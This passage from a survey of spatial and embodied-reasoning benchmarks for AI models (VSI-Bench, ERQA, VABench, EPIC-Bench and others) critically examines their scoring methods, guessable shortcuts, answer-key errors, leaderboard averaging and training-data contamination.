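These 2026 scores are far higher than those from 2025, but they come from a different kind of test. The probe was trained on 60% of each dataset and tested on the rest, without seeing the wording of any question. Its MVPBench data included only the 4,943 pairs about whether an event is plausible. V-JEPA's score of 95.0% therefore doesn't show that it outperforms people, who scored 92.9%. The IntPhys 2 results also come from only 51 test scenes, so each has a margin of error of about 12 points or more, and the order of the top three could easily change.

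The probes do show that 16 frames usually contain enough evidence and that these encoders preserve it, even in rendered scenes. When Punzo and colleagues shuffled the training labels within each scene, the scores fell to between 8% and 20%, so the probes' flexibility alone does not explain their success. With a single frame repeated 16 times, VideoMAE's score on IntPhys 2 dropped to chance.

Shuffling the 16 frames affected scores less than one might expect. On MVPBench, V-JEPA's probe still got 72% of the pairs right, and on IntPhys 2, the score for a newer version, V-JEPA 2.1, didn't change. This is reasonable for some violations, since a ball that is red in some frames and blue in others looks wrong in any order. But it means that a model can do well on part of either test by detecting inconsistencies between frames, without tracking how the event unfolded.

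The probes learned from hundreds of labelled examples from IntPhys 2 and thousands from MVPBench, while the language models had none. An encoder may preserve the difference between possible and impossible events without indicating which is which, and a probe can learn that from the labels. The language models also use their own encoders, which may preserve less of this difference.

One could check a language model directly by asking two more questions about each video in the ball scene, whether there was a brick in the path and whether the ball changed course. A model that gets either wrong has a problem with perception or memory. If it correctly reports that the ball went straight through the brick but still calls the video possible, the frames and graphics cannot have caused the error.

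## Measuring rooms from video: VSI-Bench

Unlike IntPhys 2 and MVPBench, which cover events that last a few seconds, VSI-Bench tests models on the layout and dimensions of a space. The model gets a video that someone recorded while walking through a home, an office or a factory, then answers questions. Two objects in a question, such as a kettle and a suitcase, may never appear in the same frame, so the model has to combine views from different moments.

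Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced the test in *Thinking in Space*. It has 5,130 questions about 288 videos.

### From a 3D scan to a question

The videos come from three research collections, ScanNet, ScanNet++ and ARKitScenes, which also contain a 3D scan of each scene. Every labelled object in the scans has a box around it with a known position and size, so a program can calculate most of the answers. The examples in this table all come from one apartment.

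| Task | Questions | Example | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object size | 953 | How long is the sofa's longest side? (282 cm) | The sofa's box |
| Absolute distance | 834 | How far is the kettle from the suitcase? (1.8 m) | The gap between the two boxes |
| Object count | 565 | How many bookshelves are there? (2) | The number of labelled bookshelves |
| Room size | 288 | What is the floor area? (54.1 m²) | An outline around the scanned points |
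| Relative direction | 968 | If I stand by the sofa and face the suitcase, where is the microwave? | The positions of the three objects |
| Relative distance | 710 | Is the microwave, bin, pillow or plant closest to the shoe rack? | The gaps between boxes |
| Order of appearance | 618 | In what order do the microwave, sofa, bin and pillow come into view? | The moment each object fills enough of the picture |
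| Route | 194 | Which way should a robot turn at the table to reach the power strip? | A route that a person wrote |

The first four tasks require a number, and the others are multiple choice.

For the question about the kettle and the suitcase, the program:

1. takes the boxes around the two objects from the scan
2. spreads points evenly through both boxes
3. measures the distance from each point in one box to each point in the other
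4. keeps the smallest distance, 1.8 metres, as the answer
5. puts the names of the objects into a fixed question template.

People then try the questions without knowing the answers and flag any that seem wrong or ambiguous. Other rules remove questions whose options are too close together. For instance, the program drops a relative distance question if two options differ by less than 15 centimetres, or 30 in a large room.

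### Partial credit for numbers

Nobody can tell from a video that a gap is exactly 1.8 metres, so Yang and colleagues give partial credit. If the true value is *y* and the model answers *ŷ*, the relative error is |*ŷ* − *y*| / *y*. The score, called mean relative accuracy, is the share of ten limits that this error stays below:

MRA = (1/10) × Σ 1[ |*ŷ* − *y*| / *y* < 1 − *θ* ], for *θ* = 0.50, 0.55, …, 0.95

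The term 1[…] equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. The limits, 1 − *θ*, run from 0.50 down to 0.05.

Suppose the true distance is 4 metres and the model answers 3.5. The relative error is 0.5 / 4 = 0.125. This is below the eight limits from 0.50 to 0.15 but above 0.10 and 0.05, so the answer scores 0.8. An answer of 3 metres would score 0.5, and an answer of 2 or 6 metres would score 0.

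The formula suits distances better than small counts. A model that counts three chairs in a room with two has an error of 0.5 and scores zero, while one that counts two in a room with three has an error of a third and scores 0.4. When a model is unsure of a count, guessing low is therefore the better strategy for its score.

### People and models in 2024

Yang and colleagues had people answer 400 of the questions, 50 for each task, and let them watch the videos as often as they liked. The participants averaged 79%. They scored between 94% and 100% on counting, layout, routes and order of appearance. They were much less accurate at estimating sizes and distances, and the models came closest to them on those tasks.

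On the same 400 questions, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 48.8%, the best result of any model, and GPT-4o scored 35.6%. Always giving the most common answer for each task would score 34.0% on the full test, the same as GPT-4o and higher than seven of the 12 open models.

Yang and colleagues prompted Gemini to explain its answers and sorted 163 of its errors by hand. They attributed about 71% to spatial reasoning, rather than to unrecognised objects or faulty logic. In one case, the camera panned right from a bed to a window, and Gemini answered that someone walking from the door to the bed would have to turn right to face the window, when the correct turn was left. Gemini wrote these explanations after answering, so they may not show how it reached its answers, but such errors could plausibly come from following the camera's movement instead of the room's layout.

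### Reasoning in words and drawing a map

Asking Gemini 1.5 Pro to reason step by step, which usually helps models with mathematics, lowered its average on VSI-Bench by about 4 points. Its scores for estimating object and room size fell most, by 8 to 21 points. But the same prompt raised its score on a general video test from 77.2% to 79.8%. Taking the majority answer from five step-by-step attempts still left its VSI-Bench average 1.1 points below that of direct answers.

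Drawing a map seemed to work better. When Yang and colleagues asked Gemini to place the objects on a 10-by-10 grid before answering, its accuracy on relative distance rose from 46% to 56%. This is the paper's best-known result, but it appears to rest on the 50 relative distance questions in the small set, where 10 points is only five more correct answers. With maps, the open model LLaVA-Video-72B got three more questions right, while its smaller version got four fewer. The evidence is stronger for accurate maps. When Gemini received the true positions on a finer, 20-by-20 grid, it got 78% right, or 16 more questions than without a map.

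On Gemini's maps, the distance between neighbouring objects was within one grid unit of the truth 64% of the time, but this fell to zero for objects at opposite ends of the grid. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model forms several local pictures of a space instead of a single global one. That may be right, but their measure favours short distances. A one-unit error is proportionally larger when two objects are 1.5 units apart than when they are nine apart, so a map with the same percentage error everywhere would score worse at long range.

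Later studies confirm that reasoning in words hurts some models' performance. *OVO-S-Bench* (2026), a test of spatial understanding in streaming video, also found that step-by-step prompting lowers scores. In *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a model on about 100,000 examples each, using VSI-Bench's direction task. The version that answered directly scored 40.6%, and the best of three that wrote out their reasoning scored 31.8%.

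### What a model can guess without the video

In the original paper's blind test, where models answered without the video, Gemini 1.5 Pro's average score fell by 13 points to 32.3%, slightly below the score for always giving the most common answer. This seemed to show that the questions required the video.

In 2025, *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* challenged that conclusion. Three of its five authors had also built VSI-Bench. The researchers applied their stricter check to VSI-Bench by training a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on four fifths of the questions and testing it on the remaining fifth. They repeated this until each fifth had served as the test set once.

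The model improved from 24.7% to 42.7% without receiving any video, and from 24.0% to 46.0% on the numerical questions alone. Keeping all questions about a room in the same fifth hardly changed the gain, so the model had learned patterns that hold across rooms. Its final overall score is close to Gemini 1.5 Pro's score with video, though the two studies average their scores differently.

Some of the patterns are simple:

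- **Counts.** VSI-Bench leaves out objects that occur only once, and more than half of the correct counts are 2. According to *ReVSI* (2026), a later revision of the test, always answering "2" scores 62%. The extra points probably come from rooms with three of the object, where "2" earns 0.4. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 56% on these questions with the video.
- **Sizes.** The dishwashers in the test average 90.4 centimetres with a standard deviation of only 3.4, so someone who always answers "90" will usually get full marks. A simple statistical model that relied almost entirely on the average size of each kind of object scored 61.4% on the size questions.

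Knowing how big a dishwasher is counts as physical common sense by most definitions, and people use such knowledge to judge the scale of a room. But if a model can answer from this knowledge, its score doesn't show whether it measured anything in the video.

Models aren't normally trained on the test answers, but developers do train them on questions generated from other rooms with the same templates, and these contain the same patterns. The New York University researchers trained LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 such questions. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with video and by 18.8 points without it. A model could therefore achieve nearly all of that improvement without using the video.

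#### The debiased version

The researchers then used a hand-written filter for each task to remove the questions that were easiest to guess. The resulting benchmark, VSI-Bench-Debiased, keeps 2,362 of the 5,130 questions. Cambrian-S, in the last row, is a model trained specifically to answer spatial questions about video.

| Model | Original: video / blind | Debiased: video / blind |
|---|---|---|
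| LLaVA-Video-7B | 36.7 / 25.9 | 31.3 / 20.3 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B after training | 57.1 / 44.7 | 48.7 / 32.0 |
| InternVL3-9B | 43.6 / 32.5 | 41.5 / 28.2 |
| Cambrian-S | 66.1 / 46.9 | 58.3 / 32.3 |

After filtering, having the video gave the trained LLaVA-Video-7B an advantage of 16.7 points, up from 12.4. Removing the same number of questions at random left the advantage at 12.4, so the increase depended on which questions the filters removed. But training still raised the model's score without video by 11.7 points on the debiased version, two thirds of the 17.4-point gain with video.

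The filters also changed what the test measures, removing 86% of the medium-difficulty direction questions but only 2% of the easy ones. The researchers didn't repeat their text-only training on the new version, and they warn that it may contain new patterns. They recommend it as a separate test, not as a replacement for the original.

### Wrong answers in the key

Guessing inflates weak models' scores, and *ReVSI*, from Simon Fraser University and other institutions, shows that errors in the answer key can also make good models look worse. Some scans lack objects that are plainly visible in the video, and others give impossible heights for doors or windows. Many evaluations also give the model only 16 to 64 frames, and a question about a suitcase can't be answered from them if none shows it.

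*ReVSI* relabelled the objects in 381 scenes by hand and used separate sets of questions for models that receive 16, 32, 64 or all frames. It also balanced the counts and included objects of less typical sizes. Every closed model tested scored about the same as on VSI-Bench, or higher. Many open models did much worse, and spatial training brought much smaller gains.

They also removed every frame that showed the object to be counted, so the correct count was zero. Models with spatial training often reported objects anyway. Some models still scored surprisingly well on object size when all the frames were black, which means they were basing their answers on the typical sizes of objects.

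Other results also suggest that the original test underrated the strongest models. Gemini 3 Pro scored 52.5% on VSI-Bench in Cai and colleagues' evaluation and 60.9% on the new questions, according to *From Reasoning Failures to Composable Video Spatial Intelligence* (2026). Part of the difference may come from differences in set-up, or from *ReVSI* leaving out questions about order of appearance.

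### SenseNova-SI and eight million training examples

Cai and colleagues at SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, and Nanyang Technological University trained several open models on about 8 million examples, most of them spatial questions. They wanted to see how far training data alone could improve spatial ability. The best result came from InternVL3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, whose VSI-Bench score rose from 42.1% to 68.8%, compared with 55.0% for GPT-5.

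In its announcement, SenseTime gave averages over five tests: 60.0 for its model, 52.1 for GPT-5 and 56.2 for Gemini 3 Pro. The paper adds three tests, and GPT-5 scores higher than SenseTime's model on all three.

| Test | SenseNova-SI 8B | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 68.8 | 55.0 | 52.5 |
| MindCube | 85.7 | 56.3 | 70.9 |
| ViewSpatial | 54.7 | 45.6 | 50.4 |
| MMSI | 43.3 | 41.8 | 45.2 |
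| SITE | 47.7 | 61.9 | 62.3 |
| BLINK | 63.9 | 68.0 | 76.0 |
| 3DSR | 55.5 | 60.3 | 68.9 |
| EmbSpatial | 72.0 | 81.6 | 84.3 |
| Average | 61.5 | 58.8 | 63.8 |

SenseTime's model beats GPT-5 on average because it leads by a wide margin on VSI-Bench and on MindCube, a test of imagining a scene from other viewpoints. SenseTime's training data include MindCube's training questions and new questions about rooms from ScanNet and ScanNet++, two of the three collections used to build VSI-Bench. On the other six tests, GPT-5 averages 59.9 and SenseTime's model averages 56.2.

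Cai and colleagues checked for shortcuts in three ways:

- **The debiased test.** With 32 frames per video, their model fell from 68.7% on VSI-Bench to 62.8% on the debiased version. Cambrian-S fell from 63.6% to 55.6%. They call their model's drop substantially smaller, but the difference is about 2 points.
- **No images.** On MindCube, their model's score fell from 85.6% to 52.5% without images, so it clearly uses them. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 70.9% to 39.7%. The two models therefore gained almost equally from the images, 33 and 31 points, and most of SenseTime's lead on this test was there without them. Chance is 33%.
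- **Reordered options.** When a MindCube answer counted only if the model gave it for every order of the options, the score dropped by 10 points. An earlier model trained on MindCube lost almost 29.

These checks rule out the worst case, a model that ignores the images, but they don't show that its lead over GPT-5 comes from better spatial understanding. The best evidence for a broader skill is the model's improvement from 28.0% to 43.3% on MMSI, where people wrote each question individually, though this is still far below the human score of 97%.

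Cai and colleagues also had the model control a simulated robot arm without further training. Its success rate rose from 10.4% to 16.6% with the standard prompt and from 20.8% to 33.3% with extra hints about the objects. These percentages are consistent with 48 attempts, so the gains would be three and six more successes. GPT-4o, which had scored 34.0% on VSI-Bench, succeeded in 37.5% and 45.8% of attempts, respectively. The model's high score on VSI-Bench evidently didn't make up for its weaknesses elsewhere.

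### Floor plans, mazes and robot arms in 2026

By September 2026, the strongest general models had come much closer to human performance on spatial questions. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on 55 benchmarks. On reasoning about 3D scenes from several views, GPT-6 Astra scored 89.6% and people 94.1%. VSI-Bench apparently forms part of a separate video average, on which Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 75.6%, GPT-6 Astra 74.3% and people 82.6%. Precise measurement remained harder, and even the best model made about 2.3 times the error of a specialised program when reconstructing a scene in 3D.

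People also outperformed models in larger spaces. *KilometerVision* (2026) tested both on spatial questions about long routes. People scored 71.3% and beat GPT-5 and the other models on every task except recognising that a route had returned to an earlier place. None of the models tested were from the newest generation.

#### Blueprint-Bench 2

Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, released in May 2026, tests how well a model can draw the floor plan of an apartment from about 20 photographs. The model works through 50 apartments in a row and can keep notes on what it learns. A score of 0 means the plan is no better than a random one, and a score of 1 means it is perfect.

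Half of the score depends on which rooms connect. This half is calculated by dividing the number of connections that appear in both the real plan and the model's plan by the number that appear in either. If an apartment has six connections and the model draws six, four of them correct, the two plans contain eight different connections, so this part is 4/8 = 0.5. Most of the rest of the score compares the number of rooms and doors and how the doors are distributed.

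GPT-5.5 scored highest (0.362) among the models available at release. Gemini 4 Carbon has since reached 0.586, the same score as people, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 (0.512) and GPT-6 Astra (0.497). The tie with people is tentative because they drew plans for only 12 of the 50 apartments.

The scoring is also lenient. Andon Labs asks for relative room sizes, but none of the six parts of the score measures them. A mirror image of the correct plan gets full marks, so a model can swap left and right throughout an apartment without losing a point. Gemini 4 Carbon's result is therefore good evidence that a model can infer how rooms connect, but it provides no evidence on whether a model can judge the distances and directions that VSI-Bench tests.

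#### MazeBench

Models can also solve spatial problems by turning them into text. *From Pixels to BFS* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) introduced MazeBench, a set of 110 maze pictures, and asked models for the shortest route as an exact list of moves. GPT-5.5 solved 96 of the 100 standard mazes with medium reasoning effort and 15 with none. On the ten larger, 20-by-20 mazes, it solved four before running out of space to reason. *AlphaMaze* (2025) uses the name MazeBench for an unrelated set of text mazes.

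In their written reasoning, the models usually copied the picture into a grid of characters, then searched the grid square by square. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 31% of the mazes from pictures but 90% when it received the correct grid as text, so its main difficulty was reading the picture.

Rodríguez Salgado fairly concludes that high accuracy doesn't show human-like spatial understanding. Systematic search is still a good way to solve a maze, and a robot with a reliable grid could use it. But mazes come already divided into squares. In a living room, the model has to produce the grid itself from partial views, and this is the step where Gemini 1.5 Pro's maps went wrong. The 2024 finding about step-by-step reasoning also depends on the task and the model, since GPT-5.5 could solve hardly any of the mazes without such reasoning.

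#### VABench

*VABench* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can measure a scene well enough to act in it. The model controls one or two simulated robot arms. It chooses where to point the camera and specifies each arm movement in millimetres and degrees, without being given any object's coordinates. The 14 tasks include grasping, stacking and using tools, with 20 scenes for each.

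In one complete run, human reviewers scored the best model 100% for locating the target object and 78.9% for judging how the robot and objects were positioned. Its average success rate over three runs was only 53.9%. A model can identify which cup to pick up and roughly where it is, yet close the gripper two centimetres too high. Planning and the program that carries out the movements also affect success, so spatial errors don't account for every failure.

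In one matched comparison, the success rate rose from 27.9% with fixed views to 57.5% when the model controlled the camera. VSI-Bench can't measure how well a model chooses its views because its videos are prerecorded.

Success also depended on familiar shapes and layouts. One model's success rate fell from 80.0% to 47.9% when the objects or their arrangement changed. In a longer task with five objects, the best model placed 61 of 100 objects correctly but never completed the full set. Errors on individual placements could explain this without a separate weakness in long tasks. If each placement independently succeeds 61% of the time, all five succeed in about 8% of attempts (0.61⁵), and the chance of no complete success in 20 attempts is about one in six.

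## Questions about what a robot sees: ERQA and its successors

ERQA, short for Embodied Reasoning Question Answering, requires less precision than VABench. The model is shown one or more still images, many of them from robots or head-worn cameras, and answers a multiple-choice question about what is happening or what a movement would achieve. Google DeepMind published the test in March 2025 with *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the report on its first Gemini models for robots.

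### The 400 questions

Google's researchers labelled all 400 questions by hand. They took some of the pictures themselves and got the rest from five research collections, which show robots at work or people's hands during everyday and assembly tasks. NVIDIA also used one of these collections, HoloAssist, but Google's researchers used only pictures from it and wrote new questions.

EvalScope's *ERQA*, the documentation for a program that runs the test, reproduces an item about a robot gripper, a can of soda and some wooden steps. Someone has drawn a yellow line over the picture, and the model has to say what will happen if the gripper follows it. The options are that the robot:

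- puts the soda on the steps (the right answer)
- moves the soda in front of the steps
- moves the soda to the very top of the steps
- picks up the can and moves it up.

The hard part is judging depth. In a flat picture, a line that ends on a step can look almost the same as one that ends in front of it, so the model has to infer where the line would run in the room.

EvalScope also gives the number of questions in each category. The descriptions here are informal.

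| Category | Questions | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial reasoning | 84 | Where things are in relation to each other |
| Action reasoning | 72 | Which movement would achieve something |
| Trajectory reasoning | 66 | Where a path leads |
| State estimation | 55 | What condition an object or robot is in |
| Task reasoning | 38 | Goals and steps |
| Multi-view reasoning | 37 | Matching several pictures of a scene |
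| Pointing | 34 | Which marked place fits a description |
| Other | 14 | |

About 28% of the questions come with more than one picture. These questions average about three pictures each, and one has 16; the whole test has 630. Google's researchers found questions with several pictures harder than those with one. A robot may have one camera on its head and another on its wrist, so a cup on the left of one picture can be on the right of the other. To combine the two pictures, the model must recognise that both show the same cup.

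### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Google's researchers ran the first tests in February 2025, once with a direct answer and once with an instruction to reason step by step.

| Model | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental | 48.3 | 54.8 |
| GPT-4o | 47.0 | 50.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46.3 | 50.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.3 | 40.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.5 | 45.8 |

With 400 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the top three models were statistically tied on direct answers. Guessing would get 25% if every question had four options, but many are yes/no questions. If these made up a fifth of the test, guessing would get 30%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's direct answers would be little better than guesses.

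Every model did better with step-by-step reasoning, but the same kind of prompt lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on VSI-Bench. This may be because the questions differ, since a model can reason in words about what a gripper will do next, but words don't help much in estimating the length of a sofa.

The newest scores come from Google's launch of Gemini Robotics-ER 2 in July 2026. This model plans a robot's actions and leaves the movements to other software. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that it leads on ERQA, and Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, a software company's blog post, lists the figures:

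| Model | ERQA | Success, from pictures | Success, from video | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | 78.5 | 87.7 | 82.4 | 57.4 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 73.0 | 83.3 | 75.4 | 43.9 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 72.5 | 82.9 | 76.0 | 42.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.2 | 83.6 | 81.0 | 37.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.2 | 83.1 | 74.7 | 46.2 |

Gemini Robotics-ER 2 answered 22 more ERQA questions correctly than Gemini 3.6 Flash, a general model. That lead is just inside the margin of error of about 6 points, so it could be due to chance. The comparison also doesn't show what the robot-specific training added, because Google built Gemini Robotics-ER 2 from the older Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to Google DeepMind's official description of the model, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026). GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Opus 5.5 were not part of the comparison.

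GPT-5.6 Sol's ERQA score is hard to believe. It is lower than GPT-4o's from 17 months earlier, even though GPT-5.6 Sol matches most of the other models at judging success from pictures. A low reasoning setting or a problem with reading its answers is more likely to have caused the low score than poor understanding.

The last two columns use video, which ERQA lacks. In the progress test, the model sorts each frame into one of five levels, from 0–20% done to 80–100% done. Guessing would get about 20% right, and the best model gets less than 60%. The score treats all errors equally, so placing a frame that is 39% done in the 40–60% level counts the same as placing it in the 80–100% level. Hansen and Xu also report how accurately the model finds the moment of an event, such as when to stop pouring coffee. It is off by 0.96 seconds on average, which is enough to overfill a small cup.

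### ERQA+ and ERQA-Plus

Two later tests have almost the same name. ERQA+ comes from the FlagEval team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), and ERQA-Plus comes from researchers in Singapore.

#### Harder questions on new pictures

BAAI's team objects that too many of ERQA's questions have only two options and that its pictures come from older collections, which models may have seen in training. The team also says that most of the pictures show general scenes such as streets. That claim is hard to reconcile with the five sources Google lists, which all show robots or first-person views, unless most of the pictures are Google's own.

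Their 800 questions use frames from recent first-person and robot videos. Only 35% are multiple choice. Most of the others ask the model to sort, match or count, which makes a lucky guess much less likely. Four objects can be put in 24 orders, for instance, so a random order is right about 4% of the time. The team also removed questions that GPT-5 mini could answer from the text alone.

| Model | ERQA | ERQA+ |
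|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.0 | 57.3 |
| GPT-5 | 59.3 | 45.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.3 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 49.5 | 34.0 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 36.0 | 15.0 |

BAAI's team points out that the new test separates strong models from weak ones much better. Some of this comes from the team keeping only questions that at least two of six smaller models, including Phi-4 Multimodal, got wrong. The team also had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe each picture, then removed questions that a text model could answer from the description. This tends to discard questions about things that Gemini 2.5 Pro sees well, which may be one reason that model fell from 2 points behind GPT-5 to 10 points behind.

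Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 83% of questions about matching views of the same scene but only 38% of those about comparing distances. Even the strongest models often judged distance by how far apart things looked in the flat picture.

#### More questions on the old pictures

*ERQA-Plus* (Yang and Fernando, 2026) keeps ERQA's 630 pictures and adds 81 others. GPT-4o wrote new questions about the pictures, Gemini 3 Pro judged each question, and GPT-4o revised the weak ones. Yang and Fernando sort the resulting 1,766 questions into 12 kinds of reasoning so that developers can see which kinds a model is bad at.

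The best model tested, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, scored 83.4%. The smaller Qwen3-VL-8B scored 81.9%, but in BAAI's tests it got only 41.8% on ERQA. Most of the pictures are the same, so the new questions must be far easier. One likely reason is that GPT-4o, which got about half of ERQA wrong, can't reliably write questions about details it doesn't notice. The quality control also has limits, since Gemini 3 Pro's ratings of 300 questions had a correlation of only 0.42 with people's. Yang and Fernando conclude that such judges aren't good enough on their own.

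They report persistent weaknesses in spatial and procedural reasoning, predicting events and inferring intentions. Their results for the best model differ from this pattern. The question counts in this table were calculated from the published percentages.

| Kind of reasoning | Questions | Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Intentions | 38 | 92.1 |
| Event prediction | 38 | 86.8 |
| Spatial | about 560 | 80.7 |
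| Procedural | 115 | 80.0 |
| Path planning | 15 | 60.0 |
| Temporal | 15 | 46.7 |

The model did better than its own average on intentions and event prediction, and only about 3 points worse on spatial and procedural questions. Its lowest score was on temporal reasoning, where it answered 7 of 15 questions correctly, with a margin of error of about 25 points either way. Yang and Fernando call RoboBrain2.5-8B's results on temporal reasoning and path planning their most significant finding, because this small, robot-trained model beat the larger one by 27 points, or four questions, on each. Robot training may well help here, but a test meant to diagnose weaknesses needs far more than 15 questions of each kind.

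Yang and Fernando also had the models answer in their own words, and a program measured how similar in meaning each answer was to the correct one. Such measures often rate "left of the plate" and "right of the plate" as nearly identical, so they are poorly suited to marking spatial questions.

### Marking the place instead of choosing an answer

A multiple-choice question contains much of the information a robot would have to find for itself. For example, the option "the robot puts the soda on the wooden steps" reveals that there are steps, that they are wooden and that they matter. A robot has only the image and an instruction, from which it must work out which part of the image to reach for.

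In Google's own report, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental had similar ERQA scores, which hid a large difference in their ability to point to things. When asked to point to parts of objects, such as a handle, GPT-4o hit the right area 16% of the time and Gemini 45%. In a test of pointing to free space, the scores were 21% and 39%. Some of the gap may come from output rather than sight, since a model can recognise a handle and still be bad at writing down its coordinates. Either problem would misdirect a robot that depends on those coordinates.

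*EPIC-Bench* (Shan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can mark the correct region. Its 6,661 items span 23 tasks in finding objects, moving through a space and handling things. People outlined the correct region for each item. A model might have to mark the floor that a robot can drive on, the part of a tool to hold, or every object that the gripper is touching.

The main measure compares the region that the model marks with the true one:

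IoU = area in both regions / area in at least one of them

Suppose a mug covers 1,000 pixels and the model marks 1,200, of which 800 are on the mug. The two regions together cover 1,400 pixels, so the IoU is 800 / 1,400 = 0.57. Unlike a right or wrong multiple-choice answer, IoU measures how far off the model was, and the marked region shows the kind of mistake, such as choosing the wrong mug, or the right mug but not its handle.

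Many items are also scored on the number of objects the model marks. An instruction can fit several objects or none, so a model that always marks something will get some items wrong. Multiple-choice tests rarely check whether a model can recognize that nothing fits, as with NVIDIA's driving question, which had four bad options.

Shan and colleagues used a simulated gripper to measure how marking errors affect grasping. Gemini 3 located the right object in 80% of attempts when the instruction was a simple name such as "cookie box", but in 45.5% when it was a description such as "the red object pointed to by the scissors". The gripper succeeded 90% of the time when it received the true outline, so most of the failed grasps began with a badly marked target.

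Shan and colleagues tested more than 80 models on EPIC-Bench. Most scored well below people on the complex items, especially those about materials, contact between objects, and the parts of an object that a task requires. Models built for robots had no clear advantage. Reasoning models generally scored highest, but reasoning lowered scores for some models and tasks.

Marking has its own bias, because it favours models that can draw an outline over those that can only draw a box. A rod 20 centimetres long and 2 wide that lies diagonally across the picture fills only 40 of the about 242 square centimetres in the smallest upright box around it. A model that drew this box exactly would therefore get an IoU of 0.17. The difference matters to a robot, since most of the box is table, but a low score doesn't always mean that the model failed to recognise the object.

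### Averages over many tests

Developers increasingly report results across many tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5*, a product page for a 2025 model, gives an average over 15 tests, including ERQA, VSI-Bench, NVIDIA's questions and the minimal video pairs. The model averaged 62.8, GPT-5 60.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 59.3. Its 2.2-point lead over GPT-5 is a total of 33 points across the 15 tests, which could all come from one test, much as SenseTime's lead over GPT-5 came from two.

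Counting wins has a similar problem. Embodied-R1.5, a model with 8 billion parameters, has the best result on 16 of 24 tests, ahead of much larger general models. But a win by a tenth of a point counts as much as a win by 20 points, and the number of wins depends on which 24 tests the developers included.

An outside organisation can at least choose the tests without favouring its own product. BAAI did this on a large scale with REAL, an evaluation system launched on 24 November 2026, though BAAI also develops robot models. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reports in *智源推出物理AI全维度评测体系，四大榜单公布* (2026) that REAL's embodied reasoning list covers 30 models and 13,262 questions from 27 public tests. Separate lists rank video generators and models that control robots.

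Gemini 4 Argon came first with 75 points, and the top three were all closed general models. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was fifth with 65.8. The best model built for robots, RynnBrain1.1-122B-A10B, came 18th with 49.5. Robot training evidently didn't make up for weaker general ability on a broad set of questions that RynnBrain's developers didn't select.

If each question counts equally, a score of 75% has a margin of error of 0.7 points on 13,262 questions, compared with more than 4 on ERQA. Adding questions reduces the effect of luck, but not the effect of shortcuts or errors in the answer key.

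Points also don't mean the same thing on every test, because guessing earns more on some tests than on others. Suppose one model gets 70% on a yes/no test and 40% on a marking test, where guessing gets almost nothing. A second model gets 80% and 30%. Both average 55%, but if each score is measured as the fraction of the distance from chance to a perfect score, the first model averages 40% and the second 45%. A fair average would need this correction for each test, and someone would still have to decide how much weight to give a question about a floor plan relative to one about a gripper.

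The most useful result from REAL is its breakdown of scores by skill. Averaged over the models, the score was 83.8% for understanding science and 37.8% for short-term memory. That 46-point gap is much larger than the 25.5 points between the models in first and 18th place. Some of the gap may come from differences in how hard the questions are, but it is consistent with the trouble models have with hidden objects and the order of events. Robots need short-term memory for tasks such as keeping track of which drawers they have already searched, and a high science score doesn't make up for lacking it.

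BAAI is cautious about rankings. In 北京商报's *物理AI有了新考场* (2026), a newspaper report on the launch, it describes existing tests as fragmented and too far from practice. The reasoning list combines 27 of them but keeps their questions. BAAI's president, Wang Zhongyuan, told 邱 (2026), in *客户不买单，具身智能的“第一”还值几个钱？*, that first place in a test doesn't show that a system will work reliably in a real environment. Wang said that so many people use chatbots that they discover within days if a model has been tuned to top a leaderboard, whereas few people have a robot at home that could expose a bad model.

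### When the test is part of the training data

All 27 tests in REAL are public, so their questions can end up in a model's training data. A result counts as held out only if the model never trained on the test questions. With GigaBrain-0.7, a robot model from August 2026, the developers were unusually open about such a problem and stated that their final training data overlapped with the evaluation set.

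The effect depends on three numbers. If a share *o* of the test was in the training data, and the model gets a share *m* of those questions right and a share *a* of the new ones, then

score = *o* × *m* + (1 − *o*) × *a*

Suppose the model has seen 20% of the questions and gets 95% of them right, compared with 60% of the others. Its score is 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 60 = 67%, which is 7 points above its accuracy on new questions. That gap is larger than Gemini Robotics-ER 2's lead over Gemini 3.6 Flash on ERQA. A reader can't calculate the 60% from the 67% alone.

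The overlap may have inflated GigaBrain-0.7's score, but we can't tell from the score alone. The model may have learned little from the shared examples, or it may do just as well on new ones. Comparing it with a model that wasn't trained on any of the test examples isn't fair. Developers can fix this by reporting the score only on test examples that weren't in the training data, or by retraining the model without the shared examples.

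Overlap can also be partial. A model trained on HoloAssist may recognise a kitchen in one of ERQA's pictures without having seen the question. This helps the model less than knowing the answer would, but a search for copied questions wouldn't find this kind of overlap.

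## Driving questions with the pictures removed: DriveBench

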